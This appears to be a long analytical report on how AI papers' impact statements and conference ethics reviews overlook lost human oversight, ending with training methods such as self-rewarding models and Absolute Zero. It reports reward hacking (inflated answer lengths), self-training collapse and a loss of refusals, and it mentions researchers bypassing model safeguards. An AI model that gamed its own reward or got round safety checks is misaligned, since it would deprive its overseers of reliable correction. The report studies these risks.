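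The survey respondents were answering an easier question than the researchers were, so this doesn't mean that the public is better at foresight. The survey asked about language technology in general, while an ethics statement concerns one paper, and a researcher may worry about losing control of AI without thinking that a new translation method contributes to it. No respondent quoted in the study explains how a particular technique would cause that loss. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly aged 20 to 40, whom the team reached through online platforms and mailing lists. Still, laypeople in 2024 were familiar enough with the idea of losing control of AI to bring it up unprompted.

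Checklist answers are less encouraging than free-form statements. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from the checklists published with 3,214 EMNLP 2025 papers. They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Across all questions, 44.9% of the justifications for answering "no" were very short or empty, and 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

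Jinnath and Zhao think that no author should dismiss the question about risks. That seems too strict, since some linguistics papers carry no risk worth a paragraph. Their 53% measures something different from the 10% who opted out in 2020, and the two figures come from different fields and forms, so the gap between them doesn't show that authors have stopped trying. It is at least consistent with the simpler idea that more people will decline a question if they can do so by ticking a box.

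The old argument that theoretical work has no societal impact still appears in checklist answers. *Lost in Transmission* (2025), a NeurIPS paper on why language models fail at certain kinds of reasoning, states that "we see no broader societal impact" because the work analyses a mathematical model of what language models can do. This may well be correct, but the answer is based on the type of work, and someone proposing a new training algorithm could write almost the same sentence.

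Two audits of narrower fields show that what authors write depends heavily on what they are asked and on which harms are already in the news. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) first looked at a 2024 conference on music information retrieval that offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of those statements only reported that a board had approved the study, and two others didn't discuss ethical implications either. In the remaining 29, the most common harms were copyright infringement (45%) and lost jobs (28%). "Loss of agency" was one of the rarer harms, but here it refers to musicians' creative freedom.

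The second conference in their audit, on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement and asks for details such as funding sources, conflicts of interest and participants' consent. Of 50 papers that mentioned AI, 49 complied, and most wrote about what the guidelines listed. Barnett and colleagues then examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, most of them with authors from industry. Thirteen had a statement, but only two of these discussed copyright infringement, the top concern at the first conference. The sample is small and partly hand-picked, so the contrast is weak evidence at best.

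Authors often report no measures against misuse even when the danger is obvious. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) audited papers in their own field, research on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks on test systems. The 2026 version of their audit covers 54 papers, of which 37% had a separate ethics section and another 31% discussed ethics elsewhere in the text. Authors acknowledged in 57% of the papers that others could misuse their system, but they reported a concrete measure against misuse in only 15%.

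Some of that gap depends on which measures count. Happe and Cito counted measures such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to language models. If general security advice also counts, the 15% rises to about a third. Far more authors, 91%, described how they had kept their own experiments from doing damage. In nine papers the researchers reported getting around a model's safeguards, but none of the nine mentioned telling the company that provided the model.

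The audit also covered whether authors considered how future models would affect their results. This matters for capability research because these agents run on general-purpose language models, so a published agent can become more dangerous when someone connects it to a better model, even if its authors do nothing further. Nine of the 54 papers mentioned that future models would affect how well the system worked, and most of those presented this as an improvement. Only two pointed out that the potential for abuse would also grow.

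## Why do authors leave such risks out?

Authors who don't mention a loss of oversight may have spent little time on the statement, not thought of the risk, or thought of it and preferred not to write it down. Many authors say that a general-purpose method has no foreseeable consequences. No published study appears to have asked authors why they left out oversight in particular, so most of the evidence concerns harm to society in general.

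### Effort and attitude

In 2020, when the NeurIPS requirement was new, Abuhamad and Rheault asked researchers how they had dealt with it (*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*). They advertised an anonymous online questionnaire on social media, mailing lists and chat channels. Of the 50 people who answered, most were academics and 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

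The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Almost half said writing it wasn't challenging. Some resented the task, including one respondent who wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

Authors had little reason to put more effort into their impact statements. More than three quarters of submitters believed the statements did not influence decisions, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Most of those who spent less than an hour on the statement still had their papers accepted.

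The survey is small and its respondents were self-selected, in a year when NeurIPS received over 9,000 papers. The percentages for submitters are based on about 37 people, so one person's answer changes them by almost three points. Abuhamad and Rheault also didn't check whether their respondents resembled NeurIPS authors in general.

Later checklists also show signs of low effort. Jinnath and Zhao found that 17.1% of the EMNLP 2025 main-track authors who answered "no" to the question about risks left the justification blank. This was the highest rate for any question, compared with 3.1% for the question about using AI assistants. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) answered the impact question in its NeurIPS checklist with a lightly edited version of ICML's ready-made sentence.

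Low effort explains why impact statements lack detail better than it explains why they don't mention oversight. Although two hours is too short to study how a technology might affect society, it is plenty of time to write that a model now grades its own answers and that nobody reads them.

### Imagination

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, suspected that researchers often don't think of the harm at all. They took the phrase "failure of imagination" from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that forecasts can go wrong through a failure of nerve, when people can't believe that a new technology is possible, or a failure of imagination, when they accept the technology but picture its future too simply. Boyarskaya and colleagues thought that AI researchers were mostly at risk of a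 failure of imagination, since they already tend to believe that AI can solve almost any problem.

One review of the impact statements in 35 preprints of accepted NeurIPS 2020 papers found that some authors considered only harms to companies or outright disasters, and overlooked harms to individuals. Others treated a technical advance as a benefit to society in itself, or attributed the risk to engineers and users who might misapply the method. Some statements were better. Pleiss and colleagues, for instance, warned of "over-reliance on fully automated methods", which comes close to a concern about oversight.

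Boyarskaya and colleagues read the 35 papers that were already online before a workshop deadline, and some authors may have revised their statements afterwards. They didn't report how many statements fitted each pattern, so their reading shows that the patterns exist but not how common they are. Their explanation, failure of imagination, is also a conjecture. A statement that omits a harm looks the same whether its authors never thought of the harm or chose not to mention it.

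Some evidence suggests that many researchers lack knowledge about oversight specifically. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, many of them NeurIPS authors. He asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of all respondents, 58% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, compared with 63% of academics. Only about 10% of the people he contacted responded, and awareness may have grown since. Researchers who don't know the term can also still notice an oversight problem, such as nobody reading a model's answers.

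Researchers do discuss related risks when asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eight of the 25 came through conference workshops, including one called "Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision".

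These 20 people had agreed to an interview on this subject, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the 20 can't be treated as representative of the field. But their answers make it less likely that researchers are unable to imagine such risks. It seems more likely that many worry about AI in general but don't connect that worry with the paper they are writing.

### Research habits

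*That's important, but...* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities about how they deal with unintended consequences during a project. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. Yet none considered them proactively. The subject came up in chance conversations, when a form required it, or after something had gone wrong.

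Many researchers assumed someone else would deal with the risks. Several relied on the ethics boards that approve studies on people, although US rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Junior researchers expected their advisers to spot problems, while some professors thought ethics courses had prepared students well. Others felt their work was at too early a stage to do harm, but none could say at what stage they would need to start looking for risks.

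Pressure to publish made this worse. One associate professor said that AI researchers could start a project and have a written paper in three months. Do and colleagues connect this pressure with what the sociologist Robert Merton in 1936 called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want an intended result so much that they stop considering other consequences.

Merton's idea fits the team whose model grades its own answers. Human raters are slow and expensive, so one of the team's aims is to do without them. The team doesn't intend the unnoticed errors that may follow, but it could anticipate them. Do and colleagues note that people can use the word "unintended" to excuse themselves in such cases.

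Do and colleagues chose to interview applied researchers, so they may have missed the habits of people who invent general training algorithms. They also caution that participants may have exaggerated their concern, since few people would tell an interviewer that they don't care about harm.

Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...*, found similar habits in companies. They interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies, whom they recruited partly through their own contacts. Sixteen said they started thinking about the impact statement only near the paper deadline. All but two confused the effects of research on society with the ethics of conducting it, such as protecting the privacy of participants.

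Many of the 25 participants thought that product teams should deal with any harm, since those teams decide how to use the research. One participant, who works on making graphics algorithms more efficient, saw no need to consider effects on society because the results were "tools for other researchers". The inventor of a training method could say the same, although the method may determine how much of a model's behaviour other researchers see.

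Two participants at first mentioned only malicious misuse. When they worked through a draft assessment form with the interviewers, both identified ways people could accidentally misuse their research. This is only two people, but it suggests that specific prompts can help researchers identify harms they don't mention when asked a general question.

### Incentives

Sometimes researchers see a harm and keep quiet. A junior researcher told Deng and colleagues that while working on a face-swapping algorithm, they had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse it. The researcher never raised the concern because the manager was excited and they didn't want to be "a buzz killer". Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from telling managers about possible harms. Both were describing conversations inside a company, and it is presumably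 harder to be frank in a published statement.

Prunkl and colleagues argue that this kind of pressure affects which risks authors write about. Researchers already have reasons to emphasise benefits. If they must also list harms, they have an incentive to choose minor ones, or ones that don't threaten their own or their employer's interests. A company may worry about lost sales or legal liability if its staff describe a serious risk in print.

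Prunkl and colleagues cite a precedent, an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the possible environmental, health and societal impacts of their projects. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Self-interest is one possible explanation, but applicants also said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth".

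If Prunkl and colleagues are right, authors should find misuse much easier to write about than a loss of oversight. Most of the blame for misuse falls on whoever misuses the method, but authors are themselves responsible when their method removes a check. The obvious remedy is to pay people to read the answers again, which cancels some of the savings that the paper advertises. This is an inference that the available data hardly test. Ashurst and colleagues found that opt-out rates varied far more by subject than by employer. That counts against the idea that companies stop their researchers from writing anything, but it doesn't show which harms the researchers felt free to name.

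Prunkl and colleagues also considered what effects the requirement might have. They thought it could help researchers anticipate harms, help other people act on them, encourage reflection, and reveal where the field agrees or disagrees about risks. But they thought it could also produce uninformative statements, make ethics look trivial, breed resentment and divide researchers politically. They were writing soon after the requirement began and did not measure these effects.

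Another harm on their list is a false sense of security, which can arise when authors understate or omit some risks. The benefits depend largely on good statements, but a poor one can be enough to mislead. If the self-grading team writes two careful pages about bias and disinformation, a reader may conclude that the team has examined the method's risks thoroughly, and be less likely to ask who checks the grades than if the paper had no statement.

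### Do general-purpose methods have foreseeable consequences?

Some authors deny any impact. The checklist of *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) says, "There is no societal impact of the work performed." *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) says only that its authors know of no "direct path" from their theoretical work to a specific impact, beyond "the generic effects of progress in learning theory".

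A serious argument for such answers is that a general-purpose method's effects on society depend on what thousands of other people build with it. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention software built to tell whether product reviews were favourable, which others later used to predict whether people were suicidal. They use the example to argue that general-purpose algorithms aren't neutral, but it also shows how little the original developers could have guessed. They quote David Collingridge's 1982 observation that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, when it is still easy to change. If a method has hundreds of possible uses, the choice of two or three to fit into an impact statement will be close to arbitrary.

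Few machine learning researchers have learned to forecast the effects of technology. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey didn't feel "qualified" to assess broader impact. Prunkl and colleagues point out that even ethicists and social scientists who specialise in this kind of forecasting find it difficult. They compare requiring impact statements from researchers to asking ethicists whether a concept such as fairness can be implemented in a computationally feasible way. On this view, the companies that deploy a system should assess its impact, because they know who will use it and can withdraw it. Researchers who say nothing at least avoid giving readers a false sense of security.

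This argument is largely convincing for applications but much less so for oversight, because a change in who checks a model is part of the method. The self-grading team can know that people no longer read the answers during training without knowing whether hospitals or schools will use its model. That change is present from the first training run, before anyone has used the model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a similar point about researchers who stop reading what AI systems produce for them, and describes the resulting risks as "upstream of any deployment".

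Qualifications are also a reason for authors to discuss these risks, since they know better than any ethicist or policymaker which checks their method uses. A company that later downloads the model may not know that human raters were once part of the process.

Authors can also discuss such a risk without claiming to know the future. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), a paper on systems that learn to make reusable tools, states in its checklist that no immediate harm is expected, then refers readers to a section on possible future risks and on precautions for research into self-improving systems.

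This reply covers only changes that are visible in a method's design. If a method rewards a model for correct answers and ignores how it reaches them, the model's written reasoning might gradually become unreadable without anyone intending it, and the authors would notice only if they read some of that reasoning.

Even when the change is obvious, authors still have to predict some of its effects. Whether unread errors do harm depends on how many there are and whether someone catches them later, for example when a company tests the finished model. The authors can't know what every company will do, but they can report whether anyone read a sample of the answers in their own experiments and what those readers found.

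## Does ethics review change the research?

If an impact statement omits a loss of oversight, a reviewer can still raise it. Review then changes the research only if the reviewer notices the problem and flags the paper, the people who handle the flag take it seriously, and the authors alter the method or their tests of it. Since 2020, conference organisers have published figures on the first two steps. Evidence on the third is more recent and comes mostly from one conference.

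### How conferences handle a flag

At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers only advise, but they join the group already discussing the paper, and the authors can reply to their comments. According to the 2026 handbook, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says that such rejections are rare and that it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

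The timing of ethics review limits what a flag can achieve. In 2026 the main ethics review period began on 6 July, two months after the paper deadline. Under the NeurIPS handbook, authors can't upload a revised paper while they are answering reviewers, so they can only promise changes in a later version. If NeurIPS then rejects the paper, nobody there will see that version.

*Ethics Review Process for ICLR 2023* (ICLR, 2023) explains that five program chairs went through 190 flagged papers before any ethics specialist saw them, and decided which to send to an ethics committee. If the concern was possible bias in a method or model, they sent the paper only if there was deployment or immediate harm. They also sent papers whose concerns were hard to settle. But a new training method has usually harmed nobody when its paper is submitted, so chairs who applied the same test to a concern about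 loss of oversight would not have sent the paper to the committee.

### What the conferences decided

In 2020, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen papers qualified. According to the program chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), four were rejected "because of ethical considerations" and seven were accepted on conditions. The blog's author complained that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria the chairs had used to reject the four.

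In 2021, every paper flagged at NeurIPS qualified for ethics review, including those with no chance of acceptance. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) describe the aim as educational and say they didn't want to police submissions.

| Conference | Flagged papers | Papers that got an ethics review | Accepted on ethical conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
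|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Not reported | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | At least 20 in detail | 5 | None reported |

Most of the 265 papers would have failed on technical grounds anyway, so the drop from four rejections in 13 to one in 265 is less dramatic than it looks. NeurIPS accepted 16% of the 265, or about 42 papers, and eight of those, roughly one in five, had to meet an ethical condition first. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because they thought its authors couldn't make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

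Conditions on acceptance are the strongest tool ethics review has, because authors must meet them before the paper appears. They mostly concern data and documents, though, as they did in 2020. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports seven conditional acceptances at that year's NAACL, a language processing conference, most of which involved clarifying how the authors had handled research on people.

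### How reliable is a flag?

Whether a paper gets flagged depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021, NeurIPS gave each of 882 papers to two independent committees. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the flags carried some information. Still, a paper that one committee flagged had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

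The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers only because they disliked how the results were presented.

NeurIPS ethics review worked no better in 2022 than the year before, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). Reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but chose no category for 115 of them. The form gave them no space to explain, so someone had to read all 115 to work out what the concern might be, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. NeurIPS has since made reviewers choose a category.

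Missed papers are harder to count. In both years the organisers looked for some of them by searching the submissions for keywords on topics that had caused trouble before, such as facial recognition and surveillance. In 2021 they also searched for datasets that their creators had withdrawn. These searches work well for known problems, but they can't find types of harm that the search terms don't cover.

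### What ethics reviewers ask for

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of the reviews. It covers papers from NeurIPS 2021, the first year in which impact statements were no longer compulsory. Only 32.9% of the papers discussed societal impact. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of these discussions and all 96 public ethics reviews, which concerned 50 papers.

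Authors tended to place responsibility on other people. They described harm by malicious users in 33 of the 231 statements and harm from using the method in the wrong setting in 41. Some left precautions to practitioners, some attributed the problem to their whole subfield, and some left the problem to future work. They proposed a remedy in 26 statements and had carried one out in only five.

One impact statement in the sample discussed misalignment between people and AI systems and suggested using human preference data to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment. This is a form of external supervision, but the paper left it for someone else to add later.

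Ethics reviewers did raise concerns that authors had missed. One said the authors should have mentioned that a dataset had been controversial for privacy reasons when it first appeared. Another wanted authors to acknowledge that a method for identifying members of a disadvantaged group could itself be a problem. Liu and colleagues didn't count how many concerns were new to the authors, so these examples don't show how often this happens.

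Reviewers mostly raised familiar concerns. Of the 96 reviews, 67 covered issues such as bias, questionable datasets, privacy, surveillance and environmental impact, and 21 covered policy matters such as missing ethics approvals or impact statements. Liu and colleagues do not describe any theme about people losing the ability to check or correct a model.

One exchange suggests how ethics review might change a paper on a general-purpose method. An ethics reviewer called the work a very "upstream" contribution and asked for some discussion of its possible applications. A second reviewer complained that the paper largely ignored negative implications, and the authors promised to add specific applications in social robotics and surveillance. The review filled a gap, but with harms from later uses of the method. Given the same advice, the team whose model grades its own answers could add a paragraph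 about use by spammers and hospitals without mentioning that no person reads the answers.

Reviewers mainly wanted more text, recommending additions in 64 of the 96 reviews and removals in six. They asked authors to identify or discuss an issue in 49 reviews and to reduce the harm in 26. One reviewer told authors explicitly that they didn't have to "fix" the concerns. In 14 reviews, the problem was described as belonging to a wider field. Reviewers sometimes gave this as a reason not to hold the problem against the paper, much as authors do.

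Authors answered 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased towards cooperation. The ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers were never made public, and the authors who replied were writing to people who could still influence the decision.

### What authors do after a rejection

Nishi and colleagues studied what happens once that influence ends. They chose ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions between 2021 and 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The 2021 records lacked flags, but the number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

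The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. The team searched a public index of research papers for later versions of these, using titles, authors' surnames and important terms from the abstracts. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read both papers in each pair, and kept the 446 pairs that were clearly the same project.

For each pair, they located the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the resubmission in one of five categories.

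| What changed in response to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording, such as limitations, claims or discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |

The first two rows total 370 papers (83%) whose authors did not change the flagged methods and procedures. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing identifying details from data, obtaining ethics approval or adding safety evaluations.

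If a reviewer objected that nobody reads the model's answers, the self-grading team could admit this under limitations, which Nishi and colleagues would code as mainly a change of wording. Having people grade a sample of the answers would count as a change of method. The admission would be enough for the third grade of foresight, but the fourth requires something like the human grading.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, some of which were missing from the later version. Nishi and colleagues don't say how many were dropped. They explain that authors could drop them because usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and new reviewers at the next conference might not raise it again.

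They invited the researchers behind those 25 papers to an interview, and three accepted. The first said that revisions mostly meant adding tables and metrics, and that peer review served "mostly to filter out papers". The second had cut some material, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, but still described review as "an editorial process". The third had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three interviews can't establish what researchers in general think, but they suggest that a paper can change a great deal while its authors see no reason to change the research.

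### Reasons to doubt the 83%

The figure covers only 446 of 1,857 papers, and the missing papers may well be different. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, which would be the most drastic change. Their search also ranked candidates partly by how similar the titles and abstracts were, so a project that changed direction completely was harder to find than one that barely changed. The true rate of change would be 4% if none of the 1,411 untraced projects changed and 80% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is wide because most of the projects are untraced.

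The sample also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Conferences have the most power over papers they want to publish, because they can attach conditions to acceptance. A study of rejected papers therefore tests ethics review where it is weakest. This case still matters because most submissions are rejected and many of those appear elsewhere.

Some of the flags were probably mistaken, and authors are right to ignore those. In 35% of the NeurIPS 2021 papers that had two ethics reviewers, neither reviewer saw an issue. As a rough estimate, if the same share of the flags on the 446 papers were groundless, about 290 papers would have a real concern. Even if all 76 changes were made to those papers, the rate of change would rise only from 17% to about 26%.

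With other flags, reviewers may have asked only for better wording. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly requested additional discussion, and if ICLR's reviewers did the same, many of the 153 authors who changed mainly their wording did what reviewers asked. The 83% fairly measures how rarely the research changed, but it overstates how often authors disregarded their reviewers.

The 17% figure may also be too high. Authors add evaluations for many reasons, so a change that addresses a concern may not have been a response to the flag, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without flags. They describe such a change as a necessary sign of influence but not proof of it.

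On balance, the study is good evidence that a flag on a rejected paper seldom changes a project's methods if the project continues in recognisable form. It can't measure how many projects ended because of a flag, or how often researchers avoided a problem before submitting because they expected one.

### Making a flag last

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors should confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. They would give each flag's category and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern, without showing the other reviewers the old reviews or scores.

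This would remove the reward for dropping a concession. It would also fit double-blind review better than passing on the old reviews, since NeurIPS currently tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper. But mistaken flags would last too. Authors could dispute them, but would have to do so at every new conference, even if only one person had ever held the objection.

Their second proposal would require authors to make an ethics submission before they could submit the full paper. Reviewers would look at the planned data collection and experiments while the authors could still change them. This timing makes sense for a method that removes human raters, because the team decides at the start to do without them. Planning for people to read a sample of the answers would take little effort at that stage and much more after months of training. But reviewing each of the tens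 of thousands of papers submitted every year twice would be an enormous amount of work.

They also recommend matching reviewers more closely to a paper's field, since authors tend to dismiss criticism they think rests on a misunderstanding. A close match probably matters even more for oversight than for privacy or consent, because a reviewer has to understand a training method quite well to see which check it removes.

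### Would a flag capture a loss of oversight?

None of these data have a category for concerns about oversight. ICLR's flags come in six categories, and the nearest is for "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". A reviewer worried about oversight could tick that box, but the same box covers a paper on designing toxins, and readers couldn't tell the two concerns apart from the label alone. The NeurIPS counts have the same limitation. For 2023, NeurIPS (2023) reports 122 main-track flags for discrimination, bias and fairness, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for inappropriate applications and impact. Any of these might include a few cases about oversight.

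*DataEnvGym*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, shows how such a concern could be overlooked. It introduces a testbed for AI agents that create training data for other models. According to its abstract, people currently do this work by studying a model's weaknesses and planning what data it needs, and automating the process is desirable. This capability method removes external supervision and might weaken oversight if nobody else examines the model's weaknesses.

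Three of the paper's four reviewers said that it needed no ethics review, according to the reviews in a public dataset hosted on Hugging Face. The fourth, who gave the paper the highest score of the four, flagged it for bias and for potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications, but left the box for details empty. In the written review, this reviewer questioned the heavy reliance on language models to generate data, but only because of the quality and variety of the results. The reviewer may have been worried about people no longer checking the data, or about something else, and the authors had no way to tell which.

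## Which outside checks do newer training methods remove, and what has gone wrong?

Ethics reviewers could catch a loss of oversight only if the methods caused one, so this section examines the methods themselves. Since 2024, researchers have published ways to train or improve AI systems without human ratings, without human-written tasks, without readable reasoning, and without a developer to edit the system's code. Later studies have tested the safety of some of these systems or similar ones.

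### Human ratings

Companies commonly teach a language model to follow instructions by asking people to compare its answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions to train the language model. So even in this standard method, the reward model gives most of the scores. But it learned from people's choices, and it stays fixed while the language model changes.

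Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, merged the two models into one. They trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the scoring examples, and the team kept only those that ranked answers the way people had. From then on, training used no new human judgements. Each round had four steps:

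1. A separate, fixed language model wrote new questions.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each question.
3. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the better one.

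If the four answers scored 4.3, 3.7, 3.0 and 2.0, for example, the model would learn from the answers that scored 4.3 and 2.0. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds. GPT-4, which they used as an outside judge, rated the first-round model's answer better than its predecessor's on 55.5% of test questions and worse on 11.7%. The model also became a slightly better judge, which a fixed reward model can't do. Its comparisons of two answers agreed with human rankings 78.7% of the time before the two rounds and 81.7% after them.

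The model and the human rankings still differ in about 18 of every 100 comparisons. The model may be right in some of those cases, since people make mistakes too. The rest are model errors that training can reinforce without anyone noticing, as in the example of the self-grading team.

The average answer more than doubled in length between the starting model and the final one. Judges are known to favour long answers, so this may be a symptom of reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its scores without giving better answers. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model could learn to do this. They noticed the change in length because it is easy to measure. If the model had instead come to reward a confident tone or a particular false belief, they would have had much more trouble spotting it.

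According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, was developed in response to this danger, because a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking. In Meta-Rewarding, the model also judges its own judgements, which may improve its judging but still doesn't provide an independent check.

The clearest failures come from a simpler form of self-judgement, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose a model answers a maths question with 12 in 60% of its attempts and with 15 in 30%. Training rewards 12, so 12 becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the winning answer's share approaches 100% as training continues, whether or not it is right.

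*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared majority voting with training on the true answers and found that the two performed similarly early on. At its peak, majority voting roughly doubled the original model's test scores. Performance could collapse with longer training, but stopping early avoided this.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a collapse. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a small model answered 0 both when asked how much sugar to dissolve in water and when asked the top speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning contained the correct amount of sugar, 68.4 grams, and the right formula for the wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward, though anyone who read a single answer would have seen that something was wrong.

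Wrong votes don't always harm the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports training a model on just 32 problems, chosen so that the majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. The model still improved on two sets of competition maths problems and didn't collapse, perhaps because such a small set changes a model's general behaviour very little. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still calls the question of when training without correct answers works "unsettled". Researchers have added safeguards, such as ignoring votes that are too close. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that these reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

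Experiments have shown that self-judgement can ruin a model's performance. This harm is fairly easy to detect in maths and science, where tests have known answers. But self-rewarding training is meant for open-ended questions, which have no answer key. It is plausible that errors shared by the writer and the judge will build up there unnoticed, but experiments have not yet shown this.

### Human-written tasks and answers

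Many models learn to reason by practising on questions whose answers a computer can check. People normally write or collect both the questions and the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses neither questions nor answers from people. One language model both invents the tasks and attempts them, and the correct answers come from running Python code.

Suppose the proposer writes a short program that adds up the even numbers in a list, and chooses 3, 4 and 8 as the input. Python checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain packages that could damage the computer, and gives the same output twice. The output, 12, becomes the correct answer. The solver then sees the program and the input, and has to work out the output without running any code. In other tasks, it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

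A correct answer earns the solver 1 point. The proposer's reward depends on how hard the task was:

Proposer's reward = 1 − share of the solver's attempts that succeed

The proposer's reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If the solver answers correctly in two of eight attempts, its success rate is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If it answers correctly in six, the proposer's reward is only 0.25. The proposer does best with tasks that are hard but not impossible. A wrong answer in the right format carries a penalty of −0.5, and a badly formatted answer carries a penalty of −1. Training updates the model in both roles, and the proposer then looks at some of the old tasks before writing new ones.

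Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Their best model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4% on coding and maths tests, a gain of 10.2 points. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected.

Absolute Zero keeps an objective checker, Python, which is a major advantage over having the model grade its own answers. The solver can't be rewarded for a wrong answer just because the model judges it correct. Python may even be more reliable here than human-written answer keys, which contain mistakes.

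In Absolute Zero, Python checks only whether an answer is right. When people assemble a set of problems, they know roughly what is in it and can leave things out. In Absolute Zero nobody decides what the model practises, and the reward doesn't depend on a task's content or on what else the model might learn from it. The method therefore removes a routine check, though people could still read the tasks because the system stores them.

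Four months after the Absolute Zero paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested that paper's published models for safety. It compared each model with the one it had started from, using harmful requests that a safe model should refuse or answer harmlessly.

| Starting model | Safe answers to 400 harmful requests, before and after | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code, before and after |
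|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

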